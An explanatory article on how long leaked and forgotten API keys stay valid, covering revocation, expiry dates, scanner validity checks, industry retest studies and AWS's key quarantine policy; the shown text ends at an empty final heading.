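# How long leaked and forgotten API keys remain valid

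## What an API key is and what can make it stop working

An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use an account. API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. For example, a small online shop usually has a payments company process its card payments, and that company needs to know which account each payment belongs to. The shop's developer creates a key on the payments company's website and copies it into the shop's settings, and the shop's software then attaches the key to every request. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) describes static random keys like this as the typical way for software to connect to outside services such as maps, card payments and cloud storage.

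Many API keys work until somebody deletes them. If one leaks, or its owner forgets about it, it can stay usable for years.

A credential is anything that grants access when someone presents it, such as an API key, a password, a token or a private key. Programmers often call credentials "secrets".

### How a service checks a key

When the payments company creates the key, it stores a record that ties the key to the shop's account. Each time a request arrives, the company's server looks for the key in its records. If it finds a match, it carries out the request on that account; if not, it refuses the request. Nothing in this exchange identifies the sender, so a copied key works as well as the original. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, calls this kind of credential a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it in any way that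 any other holder can.

Some services restrict the use of a key by accepting it only from internet addresses that the owner has listed, or by requiring a second string with it. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires both an identifier and a matching secret for sensitive requests. Meli and colleagues found that developers who leak one of the two strings usually leak the other beside it, which limits the protection a second string gives.

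An API key establishes both who is calling (authentication) and what the caller may do (authorisation). In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, a podcast interview from May 2026, McDaniel called this arrangement messy because an owner who withdraws the key withdraws everything that depended on it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

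### Exposure and validity

A credential is valid, or live, as long as the service that issued it still accepts it. Exposure is the period during which unauthorized people can read the credential.

Suppose the shop's developer uploads the settings file, key included, to a public repository on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. A week later she notices and deletes the file, but Git, the software GitHub runs on, keeps earlier versions that still contain the key, and anyone can open them. Even deleting the whole repository may not remove every copy, according to The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, because the old version may survive in other people's copies and in pages GitHub has cached.

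Removing every public copy of the key does not change the payments company's records, so anyone who copied it during that week can still use it. If she had left the file where it was and told the company to cancel the key, people could still have read the key but not used it. For this reason, GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* puts cancelling or replacing the credential first. Rewriting the repository's history takes careful coordination with everyone who has a copy, and it may not be worth the trouble once the credential no longer works.

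GitHub also tries to prevent exposure with push protection, which blocks uploads containing a credential it recognises. Push protection does not affect keys that are already public.

An API key's validity doesn't depend on where it was found, so cancelling a key that appears in five repositories makes all five copies useless. GitGuardian's *Validity checks* adds that when a company runs its own copy of a service alongside the public one, a credential may be valid on one server and invalid on the other.

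### The events that end a key's life

Under Jones and Hardt's standard, servers refuse a token that is "expired, revoked, malformed, or invalid for other reasons". Six events can make a correctly copied API key stop working.

| Event | Who must act | Why it may never happen |
|---|---|---|
| The expiry date passes | Nobody, once the service has set the date | The key has no expiry date |
| The owner revokes the key | The owner, who must know about the key and still have access to the account | The owner has not noticed the leak, has forgotten the key, or fears breaking a program |
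| The provider revokes the key | The provider's staff or its automatic systems | The provider does not know of the leak, or leaves the decision to the owner |
| The provider removes the key after disuse | The provider, which must have adopted such a rule | There is no rule, or something still uses the key |
| The account closes or the provider suspends it | The owner, or the provider over unpaid bills or abuse | A stored bank card keeps paying |
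| The service ends | The provider | The service stays in business |

A service can set an expiry date when it issues a credential, after which the credential stops working. The service can keep the date in its records or write it into the credential under a digital signature, which lets a server read the date and detect any alteration. A long-lived key has no expiry date, or one that is months or years away, while a short-lived token expires within minutes or hours.

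Revocation means making a credential stop working before any expiry date, and it involves two delays. The response delay runs from when a leak becomes known to when somebody revokes the credential. It depends on whether a warning reaches the right person and whether that person dares to act. The propagation delay runs from the order to revoke until the last server stops accepting the credential. Large services check keys on many machines, and the revocation has to reach each of them.

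Owners who still need access usually rotate a key, which means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. Microsoft's *Secrets lifecycle management* lists rotation and revocation as separate stages, and in practice people do replace a key without revoking the old one. Sometimes both are kept valid on purpose. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2022) describes a storage system called Knox that marks one version of a credential as recommended while an older version stays usable, so that administrators can move their machines over without an interruption. If nobody then disables the older version, both remain valid. Rotation can also miss a key. McDaniel told SE Radio that the internet company Cloudflare once believed it had rotated everything after a breach elsewhere, but it had overlooked one credential, and attackers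 got in through it.

Removing keys after a period of disuse doesn't affect a key that a forgotten backup script still uses every night. A thief's requests also count as use, so they can keep a stolen key valid too.

Closing an account normally ends all its keys at once, so it matters who holds the account. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses what to do next. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs and pays for it, holds its accounts. An operator who has lost interest in the agent may still have a card on file, so the account may stay open and its keys may keep working.

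Every row of the table except the expiry date depends on somebody's decision or on a rule that a provider has chosen to adopt. A key without an expiry date will keep working until the service shuts down if a program still uses it, the account's bills are paid, the owner does not check on it and the provider does not intervene.

### How scanners find out whether a key is valid

Secret scanning is an automatic search of code and files for credentials. Because a revoked key looks exactly like a live one, scanners often test whether a credential is valid by presenting it to the service that issued it.

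Leon's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, an account by the company that makes the TruffleHog scanner, describes how the scanner tests whether a key still works. The scanner identifies the issuing service from the type of string, sends that service a harmless request with the string attached, typically for the account's own basic profile, and reads the reply. The request should not alter data or create anything that costs the owner money. Tailscale, a networking company, has set up an address solely for such tests. GitHub's *About validity checks* describes the same approach, with a preference for requests that return no personal information. GitLab can check the tokens it issues more easily, by looking them up in its own database, according to its *Secret Detection Validity Checks*.

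A service's reply does not always make clear whether a key is valid. Leon gives the example of a service that refuses a request because the customer has sent too many. The refusal proves the key is valid, since the service had to recognise the account to count its requests. Another service almost always reports success at the connection level and puts the real answer in the body of the message. If a request never reaches the service, the failure is not evidence about the key.

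Plenty of credentials escape testing:

- Some strings are plainly credentials but carry no sign of which company issued them, and GitGuardian's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the tools that find them generic detectors. Without a known issuer there is nowhere to send the test.
- Others belong to a company's internal systems, for which no outside scanner has a test, or which it cannot reach over the network.
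- A service that accepts a key only from listed addresses will turn the scanner away, and the scanner may be unable to tell this from the refusal of a dead key.
- The provider may be temporarily down.

GitGuardian sorts credentials into valid, invalid and three classes for those it could not test, cannot test or has not tested yet. GitHub groups the last three under "unknown", and its *About evaluating alerts* says that a credential GitHub could not verify may be active. A count of only the confirmed live keys in a collection is therefore a minimum.

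A test may also leave unclear why or exactly when a key stopped working. GitLab labels both revoked and expired tokens "inactive". GitGuardian repeats its tests at intervals ranging from daily to half-yearly, depending on the customer's plan and the age and status of the case, so a key that fails today may have stopped working at any point since the previous test.

Meli and colleagues never used the keys they collected, even to check whether they worked, because a test might cost the owner money, use up a limited allowance of requests or reveal private information. They call a key "valid" if the string is a genuine key of its type, so the service may no longer have accepted some of the keys they counted as valid.

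### The argument over expiry dates

Keys without expiry dates became common because they are easy to use. McDaniel told SE Radio that an API key is the simplest way for two companies' systems to authenticate to each other, and most systems have traditionally given access to whoever has the key. Developers in a hurry care most about keeping the service running, and a key with no expiry date cannot take down a shop's checkout because somebody forgot to replace it. Even HashiCorp, which sells software for replacing such keys, accepts in *5 best practices for secrets management* that long-lived keys are safe for many uses.

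Expiry dates are useful because they end access even when nobody notices a leak, whereas revocation depends on someone learning that something is wrong. Basak and colleagues, who collected advice from practitioners' blogs and forums, found this reason given for recommending short-lived credentials. Jones and Hardt go further and require bearer tokens to have a limited lifetime, recommending an hour or less. An API key with no expiry date can be copied in the same way but lacks this safeguard.

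The argument against expiry dates is that replacing credentials can go wrong. In 2021 Microsoft's cloud platform Azure went down for 14 hours after an error in rotating a credential. Basak and colleagues cite the outage as a reason to rotate carefully. The cause was a mistake in the replacement, not a forgotten expiry date, but every expiry date forces a replacement that could go wrong in the same way. People notice an outage immediately and it is obvious who caused it, while a stolen key may do its damage unseen. That difference probably explains some of the reluctance to set expiry dates better than any weighing of the two risks.

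A key that expires in a year can give a thief most of that year to use it. Even a five-minute token may last long enough for an automated attack, and McDaniel thinks attackers are beginning to move that fast. He also wants each token to permit only one narrow task. An expired key would cause an outage in a program that people still use, but if a program has been abandoned, expiry is probably the only thing that will disable its key.

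Much of the objection disappears if software replaces the keys. HashiCorp describes systems that create a credential when a program needs one and give it an expiry time, so nobody has to remember a date. These systems take money and effort to set up, and HashiCorp concedes that many teams settle for rotating keys by hand.

A program has to prove its identity to get a new short-lived token, and if it does so with a stored key, that key is still a long-lived credential. For example, the sample reply in Jones and Hardt's standard contains a token valid for 3,600 seconds and a "refresh token", a second credential for obtaining the next one. Identity federation removes the need for a stored key by having a service accept a signed statement of who a program is and issue a short-lived token in return. McDaniel said he had seen it take hold between separate companies' platforms only within the past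 year.

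## Leaked keys retested over years

Researchers can measure how long leaked credentials stay valid by testing a group of them when they leak and retesting the same group later. They can also collect the credentials publicly visible on one day and count how many still work. Only retesting shows how fast credentials stop working, but it takes years. Single counts are easier and produce larger numbers, which readers can mistake for survival rates.

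### GitGuardian's retests

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports two retests of credentials from public GitHub uploads that the company had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

The company also published shares for the groups that leaked in later years:

| Year of the leak | Still valid in January 2026 | Time since the leak |
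|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% | 3 to 4 years |
| 2023 | 66% | 2 to 3 years |
| 2024 | 70% | 1 to 2 years |
| 2025 | 77% | up to 1 year |

The fall from 70% to 64% means that about 91% of the 2022 credentials that worked in January 2025 still worked a year later. If the remaining credentials kept failing at the same rate, about 9% a year, half of them would still work in late 2033, nearly eight years later. Both shares are rounded, and "nearly 70%" and "over 64%" would also fit a slower decline with a half-life of about ten years. Two tests are too few to show whether the rate is steady.

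In the table, 77% of the newest group was valid, compared with 64% of the oldest. This doesn't necessarily mean that owners are getting worse at dealing with leaks, because the newest credentials had been public for a year at most and their owners had had less time to act. After two to three years, nearly 70% of the 2022 group still worked, compared with 66% of the 2023 group. These two figures suggest a slight decline, although GitGuardian wrote in a post about its 2025 results that more credentials were staying valid for longer.

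Part of the difference may come from a change in what people leak. Among the still-valid credentials in GitGuardian's data, the share that gave access to cloud accounts rose from just under 10% for 2023 to almost 16% for 2024, while the share for databases fell from over 13% to under 7%. The table is also a poor guide to how any one group declines over time. The 2022 group lost six points in 2025 alone, even though the gaps between neighbouring groups shrink from seven points to four to two, as if the decline were levelling off.

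It is hard to tell how far these results apply beyond the credentials GitGuardian tested. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reports over 115,000 initially valid credentials in its analysis, but doesn't explain how the company chose them or how many dated from 2022, when it detected about 14 million new credentials on GitHub. If a disproportionate share of the 115,000 came from services whose customers rarely replace keys, the survival rate for all leaks would be lower.

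The retests also leave out all credentials that GitGuardian cannot test. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million of these in its business customers' systems alone and classes 17,000 of them as critical. Nobody knows whether they stay valid for more or less time than those it can test.

Some of GitGuardian's headlines give 64% or 70% as the share of all secrets leaked in 2022 that remain valid, but the tests covered only credentials that worked in 2022. Many strings that a scanner finds do not work. When GitGuardian searched privately run code servers and software stores that their owners had accidentally left open to the public, it found 80,000 credentials and confirmed 10,000 as valid. GitHub had more than 20,000 alerts for its own code, and about 18,000 of them came from five repositories and concerned inactive credentials, such as test data and keys already switched off.

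The table's figures come from a GitGuardian chart that labels credentials "Rotated" if they failed the test. Some may have failed because an account closed, so owners probably dealt with less than the 36% of leaks that the chart shows as rotated for 2022. A high survival rate also helps GitGuardian sell its tools.

### The first month after a leak

The retests took place years after the leaks, so they can't show when the invalid 30% of the 2022 group stopped working. Shorter studies suggest that much of the loss happens within days. GitGuardian found that owners of credentials leaked in 2023 revoked 2.6% of them within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Millions of secrets and auth keys were leaked on GitHub last year*. After five days, when GitGuardian stopped checking, 91.6% were still valid.

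Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* describes a longer study by the company that makes the TruffleHog scanner. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the company monitored public uploads to GitHub as they arrived and collected 10,000 working credentials. For the next 31 days, it checked daily whether each credential's file was still public, whether the credential was still in it, and whether the service still accepted the credential.

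After 31 days, 74% of the credentials were still valid. Owners who revoked a credential were most likely to do so in the first three days. They took down only 17% of the files, mostly within the first week, and more than half of the keys they took down still worked. The study lasted only a month, which is too short to support the word "never" in its title, though GitGuardian's retests suggest that most of the surviving keys did keep working for years.

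Meli and colleagues had already found that 81% of leaked credentials were still in the repositories after 16 days. Their study ran from October 2017 to April 2018, continuously monitoring new uploads and searching a single snapshot of older code. They found a median of 1,793 new credentials a day but never tested them, so the study couldn't show whether the credentials still worked. Leon found similar persistence five years later, when 83% of the files were still up after a month.

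The two companies' figures shouldn't be joined into one curve. In Leon's group, 74% of credentials were still valid after a month, while 77% of GitGuardian's credentials from 2025 were still valid in January 2026, though some had been public for nearly a year. The scanners recognise different types of credential, and the mix affects the results because some providers revoke leaked keys automatically while others leave revocation to the customer.

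Both sets still suggest that credentials fail quickly at first and very slowly afterwards. If Leon's keys had kept failing at the pace of their first month, about 3% would still have worked after a year and almost none after two. GitGuardian found 64% of its 2022 group still working after three to four years.

The most likely explanation is that owners respond to leaks differently. Some notice the mistake at once, or have a provider that acts for them, and their keys stop working within days. An owner who has done nothing after a month probably doesn't know about the leak, or is afraid that revoking the key will break something, and neither changes just because time passes. The keys that gradually stop working in later years may do so for reasons that have little to do with the leak, because people also close accounts, end projects and sometimes replace keys for other reasons.

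GitGuardian explains the inaction in a similar way. A company may have copied one credential into its build systems, several repositories, packaged software and a supplier's settings, and it would have to update every copy before revoking the old credential. Many teams do nothing because only that avoids breaking something immediately. Some owners give their keys longer lives because they fear missing an expiry date. One organisation told GitGuardian that it issued two-year keys because its storage software couldn't warn it when keys were about to expire.

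Warning owners often fails to get leaked keys revoked. *Leaked and Still Live*, by Truffle Security, the maker of TruffleHog, covers more than 22,000 working credentials that the company found on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025. The company told the owners, and in some cases the providers. When it checked again six months later, 80.9% of the credentials still worked and 63.7% of the developers had made no attempt to fix the problem.

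In a third of the repositories with live credentials, the developers had only replaced the credential in the file with a placeholder. In 5.9% of the repositories, developers removed a credential and later put one back.

These leaks had built up over 16 years, so the credentials had already survived the early period. At GitGuardian's rate for old leaks, about 4% would have stopped working within six months, but 19% did. Truffle Security's warnings may explain some of the difference, but the company had no comparison group of owners it didn't warn. The platform also seems to matter, since the company found that Amazon keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on the other two sites.

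### Counting the survivors on one day

Truffle Security reported a much larger number in *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, published on 29 September 2026. The company searched The Stack v3, a copy of 224 million public GitHub repositories intended for training AI models. On 27 and 28 July 2026, it tested the credentials it had found, and 543,699 of them worked.

The Stack v3 holds only the current version of each project's main branch, and the copying ended on 7 August 2025. Each file has the date it was last changed, which Truffle Security treated as the date of the leak. If a credential appeared in several files, it used the earliest date. The true date can be much earlier but not later, because the credential was already in the file by then.

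The company divided the credentials according to what GitHub offered at the time:

| Date of the leak | GitHub's protection for public code | Still valid in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2023 | Free alerts not yet available to everyone | 245,959 (45.2%) |
| February 2023 to February 2024 | Free alerts, and push protection as an option from May 2023 | 97,897 (18.0%) |
| From 29 February 2024 | Push protection on by default | 199,843 (36.8%) |

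Truffle Security says the median age was 784 days, counted up to the day of the test, but its own breakdown implies a higher figure. More than 63% of the credentials leaked before 29 February 2024, which was 879 days before the test, so the median must be more than 879 days. A median of 784 days would fit if the company had counted only up to August 2025, when the copying ended. That would also explain why it gives the oldest credential, from 2009, an age of 16.1 years. If so, the median credential had been public for about 1,140 days, or a little over three years, when it passed the test.

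The scan found very many old, valid credentials in public code, but it can't show what share of leaked credentials survives. The company counted only credentials that still worked when tested, so the second half of the scan's title, "Nobody Revoked Them", would be true whatever the survival rate was.

Calculating a survival rate also requires the number of working credentials that originally leaked, which can't be determined from the scan. The 97,897 that remain would be about three-quarters of the total if 130,000 leaked between February 2023 and February 2024, but about a tenth if a million did.

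A count on a single day also over-represents long-lived keys. Suppose 100 keys leak every day, and owners revoke 90 of them within a day while the other 10 work for 1,000 days. On any given day, about 90 short-lived keys and 10,000 long-lived ones would be public and still valid. A researcher would find that 99% of the valid keys were long-lived, although owners had revoked 90% of leaked keys within a day.

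The scan had an even stronger bias, because the copying stopped almost a year before the test. Every credential in the count was about a year old or more, so the scan does not cover the early days, when most revocations seem to happen. It also misses valid credentials that their owners had removed from the current version of the code by August 2025.

Owners have had longer to revoke older credentials, so Truffle Security's figures for earlier years would be lower even if people had always leaked at the same rate. This weakens the company's claim that leaks are becoming more frequent. Truffle Security divided the number of live credentials by the number of files last changed in the same year. It found 9.54 per million files for 2022, 11.09 for 2023 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025, the highest figure in the data.

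GitGuardian's survival shares allow a rough correction. If 64% of the 2022 credentials, 66% of the 2023 ones and 77% of the 2025 ones survived, the original rates would have been about 15, 17 and 15 per million files, with no clear rise. These numbers are only illustrative because the two companies looked at different mixtures of credentials, but the correction is about as large as the trend.

### What push protection misses

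According to Truffle Security, push protection covers more than 200 types of credential from over 180 providers and roughly halves the rate at which those types reach public code. GitGuardian also saw sharp falls in leaks of OpenAI keys and of one type of GitHub token after GitHub turned push protection on by default in early 2024. Both kinds of credential begin with fixed characters that make them easy to recognise. GitHub says push protection kept new credentials out of its own repositories while staff cleaned up the old ones.

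However, 51.8% of the live credentials in Truffle Security's scan are of types that public repositories accept by default. The largest group is 51,067 connection strings for MongoDB, a database program. Each string contains a database's address, a username and a password. GitHub doesn't block connection strings or private keys by default because they vary too much, though an organisation can switch on a broader check. GitGuardian found no noticeable fall in leaks of MongoDB and MySQL passwords after the change.

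Another 33,343 were Google API keys, which GitHub deliberately doesn't block. A Google key for showing a map is meant to appear in a web page, where anyone can read it, but a key for Google's Gemini AI models should be secret because it can be used to run up a bill. Both kinds begin with the same characters, so GitHub can't tell them apart. Whether GitHub blocks a credential can therefore depend on how its provider designed it years earlier.

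GitGuardian points out that developers can also override the block in a few clicks by declaring that the credential is only for testing or that they will fix the problem later. Private repositories have push protection only under a paid plan, so making an old private project public may expose every credential in it at once.

The block stops credentials before they leak, and the growing number it misses may explain why the survival figures have not improved more. GitHub also runs a programme that forwards leaked credentials to the companies that issued them, but Truffle Security notes that it doesn't oblige those companies to revoke them.

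The company writes that the 199,843 credentials from the period of default push protection were still working more than two years later. This can only be true of credentials that leaked before late July 2024, since the most recent had been public for only about a year.

### Keys on web pages, and what warnings achieve

Credentials also leak through live websites. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined about 10 million websites as a visitor's browser would have loaded them in September 2025. They found 1,748 valid credentials for 14 services. Some of these credentials belonged to banks and public bodies, and most were in JavaScript, the code a page sends to the browser. Several owners explained that the software that assembles their site had copied private settings into that code by mistake. The study covers only 14 of the 557 credential types the researchers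 came across, so the true number is certainly higher.

Demir and colleagues estimated how long the credentials had been public by looking for the same strings in older copies of the pages. The average exposure was 12 months, and the longest was 60 months, which was as far back as they looked.

This average measures how long keys were exposed, not how long they stayed valid. The researchers tested the credentials only at the end, so they could tell that a key had been on a page for a year and worked in 2025, but not how long it would keep working. Like Truffle Security's scan, the average leaves out keys that owners had revoked before the test. It also understates how long the remaining keys were exposed, because they were still public when the observation ended.

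The researchers then sent 9,746 emails to warn the owners, reaching 1,729 website owners and other companies, and tracked the credentials over time. In the next 14 days, the number of exposed credentials fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. But many owners had only removed the key from the page, so the number of credentials that still worked fell by just 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked, or 56% of the starting number.

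Here too, owners or providers invalidated more credentials early on, with 310 in the first two weeks and 205 in the following five months. Over those five months, the number of exposed credentials rose again, to 1,019. Demir and colleagues think most of these exposures were accidental and happened when developers put the key back while updating the site.

The researchers had no comparison group of unwarned owners, so the effect of the emails is uncertain. It was probably large, because without any warning, owners had removed only about 10% of credentials in the first month after a leak. More than half of the Amazon credentials stopped working within two weeks, but only one credential did for the messaging service Telegram and one for the link-shortening service Bitly.

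Only 70 people wrote back, and 39 of them had not known about the exposure. About 14 had known. One wrote that the problem had "regrettably remained unaddressed". Others had deliberately kept a key public because they believed it could do little damage. One company used an Amazon key that could only add data to a single stream and had decided that a safer design was not worthwhile. Some of these owners were wrong about what their keys allowed, but others were right, so a count of valid credentials includes some that nobody needs to revoke. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid credentials are low-risk.

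Warning the company that issued a credential may work better than warning its owner. In 2025 GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and found that about 4.5% belonged to website certificates, the signed files that browsers use to recognise genuine sites. About half of these, more than 20,000 keys, had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. By contrast, 64% of credentials from 2022 still worked, though much of the difference is probably because certificates, unlike most API keys, have expiry dates.

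GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails about the remaining certificates to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. It then contacted the certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates, and they revoked all of them.

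## Amazon Web Services: keys flagged as leaked that still work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases over the internet. When a customer's key leaks, AWS blocks some of what the key can do and warns the owner. Unlike the certificate authorities, it leaves the owner to revoke the key, and some owners still haven't done so years later.

### Access keys and temporary credentials

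An access key, made up of an identifier and a secret, is one of two kinds of credential that AWS accepts from programs. More than ten years ago, Kruse wrote in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, a post on AWS's security blog, that access keys stay valid until the owner disables or deletes them. AWS still describes them as credentials that do not expire.

Temporary credentials are tokens that a program requests from AWS when it needs them. They can last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, and Kruse gives a maximum of 36 hours. AWS says it may extend their validity if it cannot refresh them.

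Every access key belongs to either a root user or an IAM (Identity and Access Management) user. AWS creates the root user with the account and gives it full access. The account owner can then create IAM users for particular employees or programs. Policies, which list permitted or forbidden actions, control what each IAM user can do.

The online shop's developer may not need an access key. If the shop's software runs on a machine rented from AWS, the machine can supply it with temporary credentials and renew them automatically. Software that runs elsewhere can use identity federation or prove its identity with a certificate. AWS recommends these methods over access keys, but it still lets customers create keys without an expiry date.

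For customers who keep using access keys, AWS's *How do I securely manage IAM access keys?* recommends replacing them at least every 90 days. AWS's Trusted Advisor, which checks customers' accounts for problems, marks a key yellow after 90 days without rotation and red after two years, according to AWS's *Security*. The colour has no effect on the key. Trusted Advisor counts from the day the owner created or last activated the key, so switching an old key off and on would turn it green.

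Anyone with a leaked access key can use it to get temporary credentials, and Kruse warns that these keep working after the owner rotates the key. The owner can end them early by deleting the IAM user or adding a policy that rejects temporary credentials issued before a certain time.

### Truffle Security's retest

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that between August 2022 and August 2026 the company's scanners found 64,024 different AWS key pairs in public code, packaged software and collections of AI training data. Every pair worked when the scanners first found and tested it. On 10 August 2026 the company retested 10,616 of them, and 9,308 (88%) still worked.

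The company retested only the pairs for which it had complete credentials. It doesn't explain why it no longer had both strings for the other 53,408, although it must have had them when it first tested those pairs. Nobody knows whether those keys stayed valid at the same rate. Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026) applies the 88% to all 64,024, and IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026) reports that tens of thousands are still active, but the retest confirmed fewer than 10,000.

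The 88% also isn't a survival rate for any fixed period, because some keys entered the collection up to four years before the retest and others only shortly before it. Many had probably been public for some time when the scanners found them. The largest source was Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, where most of the datasets with keys in them were copies of older public code. Keys from such copies had already outlasted the first days after a leak, when owners are most likely to act. That may be why 88% of these keys still worked, compared with only 74% after a month in Leon's study, where the company caught keys as people uploaded them.

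Truffle Security could read the creation dates of 2,903 of the working keys. The median age was 1,831 days, or about five years, and the oldest was 17.4 years old. Trusted Advisor would mark more than half of these keys red, unless their owners had recently reactivated them.

These ages are counted from the day the owner created the key, and the leak could have happened at any time since then. A key created in 2021 may have leaked that same year or in July 2026. The ages therefore don't support Truffle Security's conclusion that almost none of the keys had leaked recently, which it based on only 25 of them being less than 30 days old. The date when the scanners first found each key would give a minimum for how long it had been public, but the company published only the overall range.

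Of the same 2,903 keys, 398 (13.7%) belonged to a user who also had a newer key. Help Net Security reports this as the share of keys that owners had ever rotated, but it's more likely the share of unfinished rotations, where the owner created a new key and never switched off the old one. Some of the newer keys may also have been for a different program. The figure can't show how often AWS customers rotate their keys, because owners who finished rotating would have deleted the leaked key, and it would have failed the retest and been left out of the 2,903.

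Many of the keys gave very broad access. About one in six of the 64,024 keys belonged to a root user. Truffle Security linked 817 of the working keys to businesses, and 768 of those gave full control of a company's account. Among the 1,157 IAM users whose permissions Truffle Security could read, 84% were full administrators, but this figure is less reliable because administrators are more likely to be allowed to read their own permissions. The company advises readers to treat such percentages as rough.

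### What AWS does when it finds a leaked key

AWS searches public sources for its customers' keys. When it finds one, it attaches a "quarantine policy" to the IAM user that owns the key. AWS says it then opens a support case, emails the account's security contact and posts a notice on the customer's AWS dashboard. AWS told mangchhe (2024), a developer who published one of these emails, that the policy would block high-risk actions such as creating another key or starting a new machine.

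The quarantine restricts the key without revoking it. AWS still recognises the key and the user it belongs to, but it refuses any action that the policy forbids. It carries out every other request that the user's permissions allow.

AWS wrote the original list of blocked actions in August 2020 with 28 entries, mostly to stop thieves from creating new users or starting machines at the owner's expense. The current version, created in August 2024 and last edited in March 2026, has nearly 100 entries and also blocks reading or deleting stored files and using AI models. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, counted about 29 additions in October 2024 alone.

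When AWS edits a version of the policy, the change applies to every user who already has that version. AWS has never edited the original version, so users who still have it are protected only against the actions that AWS listed in 2020.

Because the policy applies to the user, a replacement key for the same user has the same restrictions. The current version also prevents the user from disabling or deleting keys, which stops a thief from locking the owner out but requires the owner to revoke the leaked key from a different login, such as the root user's. AWS asks owners to leave the policy in place until they have finished securing the account, and warns that removing it early may affect whether AWS reduces the bill for a thief's spending.

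A quarantine policy doesn't work on a root user's keys, because AWS doesn't let IAM policies limit root users. These keys are the most powerful, and they make up about a sixth of Truffle Security's collection.

In the retest, 7,590 of the working keys belonged to IAM users, and 929 of these users, or 12%, had a quarantine policy, which means AWS had identified their keys as leaked. Of the 929, 112 had the original version of the policy, which Truffle Security says AWS stopped applying in 2023. Their owners had left the keys working for at least two and a half years after AWS restricted them. An AWS spokesperson told IT Pro that the company notifies affected customers whenever it learns of exposed keys.

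The true share may be higher than 12%. Truffle Security could read the list of attached policies for only 1,157 of the 7,590 users, so if it identified quarantined users from those lists, it would have missed any among the other 6,433.

It is also unclear how often the warnings work. Like the scan of The Stack v3, the retest could only find keys that were still valid, and Truffle Security doesn't say how many keys AWS has quarantined in total.

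AWS's instructions to owners may explain some of the unfinished rotations. Ichino's *Rethinking What You Need to Do When Your Access Keys Are Compromised* reprints a typical notice, which tells the owner to create a second key, move the application to it, deactivate the leaked key, check that everything still works, and only then delete it. An owner who stops after moving the application has two working keys, including the leaked one.

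AWS doesn't always recommend this order. Its page on managing access keys tells owners to deactivate a compromised key immediately, while AWS's *What can I do if I notice unauthorized activity* tells them to replace it first. For Kruse, the order depends on what the key can do. The owner may want to promptly disable a key that gives access to sensitive data, but can set up the replacement first if the key can only read data that was meant to be public.

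### Whether AWS should revoke the keys itself

AWS doesn't revoke leaked keys because doing so might interrupt a customer's business. For example, a shop might record its orders with a key that has leaked, and AWS has no easy way to know how important that key is. If AWS revoked it during the night, the shop could lose orders until somebody found the cause, even though the key might never have been used for theft.

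Replacing a key can also take a long time, even when the owner wants to. Ichino works in technical support for a company that resells AWS in Japan, where businesses often hire outside firms to run their systems, so several organisations may have to agree on what to do after a leak. Demir and colleagues also found that some owners publish low-risk keys on purpose. Revoking those would break a working system and prevent little harm.

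The quarantine also works quickly and without the owner's help. When Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, left AWS keys on GitHub as bait, an attacker was using them within five minutes, faster than any owner can be expected to react. The quarantine limited what the attacker could do until the researchers removed it to see the rest of the operation.

The main argument against the quarantine is that it leaves the key valid until the owner acts. Kruse wrote that the potential for unwanted access remains until the owner invalidates the credential. AWS says exposed long-term credentials are the most common way into customers' accounts in the incidents its response team sees, so this is a serious risk.

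AWS also has to update its list of forbidden actions as attackers change their methods. The 2020 version did not protect stored files, and AWS added AI models only after thieves could already use them to run up large bills. Until AWS adds an action to the list, the quarantine does not stop a thief from using the key for it.

The additions also weaken AWS's argument. AWS says the current policy doesn't affect a customer's existing resources, but the policy now blocks the user from reading stored files. If the shop loads its product pictures from AWS storage with a quarantined key, the pictures will disappear from its pages just as they would if AWS had revoked the key. AWS has evidently accepted that protecting a customer will sometimes break a program.

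AWS could also disable a key without deleting it. Kruse recommends that owners do this first because they can reactivate the key if an application turns out to need it. Any outage would last until the owner noticed it, found the cause and reactivated the key. That could still be expensive for a large business, but the last step would take only minutes.

Leaving the decision to customers makes the most sense when they are paying attention. AWS considers customers ultimately responsible for their keys, and offers an optional program that automatically deletes exposed ones. A business that would rather risk an outage than a theft can install it, but someone who opened an account in 2021 and forgot about it won't. That person is also the least likely to read AWS's emails.

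AWS could resolve many of these cases by quarantining a flagged key at once and disabling it if the owner hasn't replied within, say, three months. It already records when users were last active, so it could start with keys that nobody has used for a year, which are unlikely to support a business. This rule would miss some keys, because requests from thieves, and perhaps security companies' tests, would count as use. But it would probably have disabled many of the 112 keys that AWS flagged in 2023 or earlier.

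Columbia University's *AWS API Key Compromised* reproduces an undated notice in which AWS warned that it might suspend an account if the owner didn't respond within five days. AWS sent it because it had seen signs that somebody was misusing the account, so the warning may not apply to a key that has leaked but hasn't been misused. The more recent notice that Ichino reprints has no such deadline.

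### Accounts that cost almost nothing

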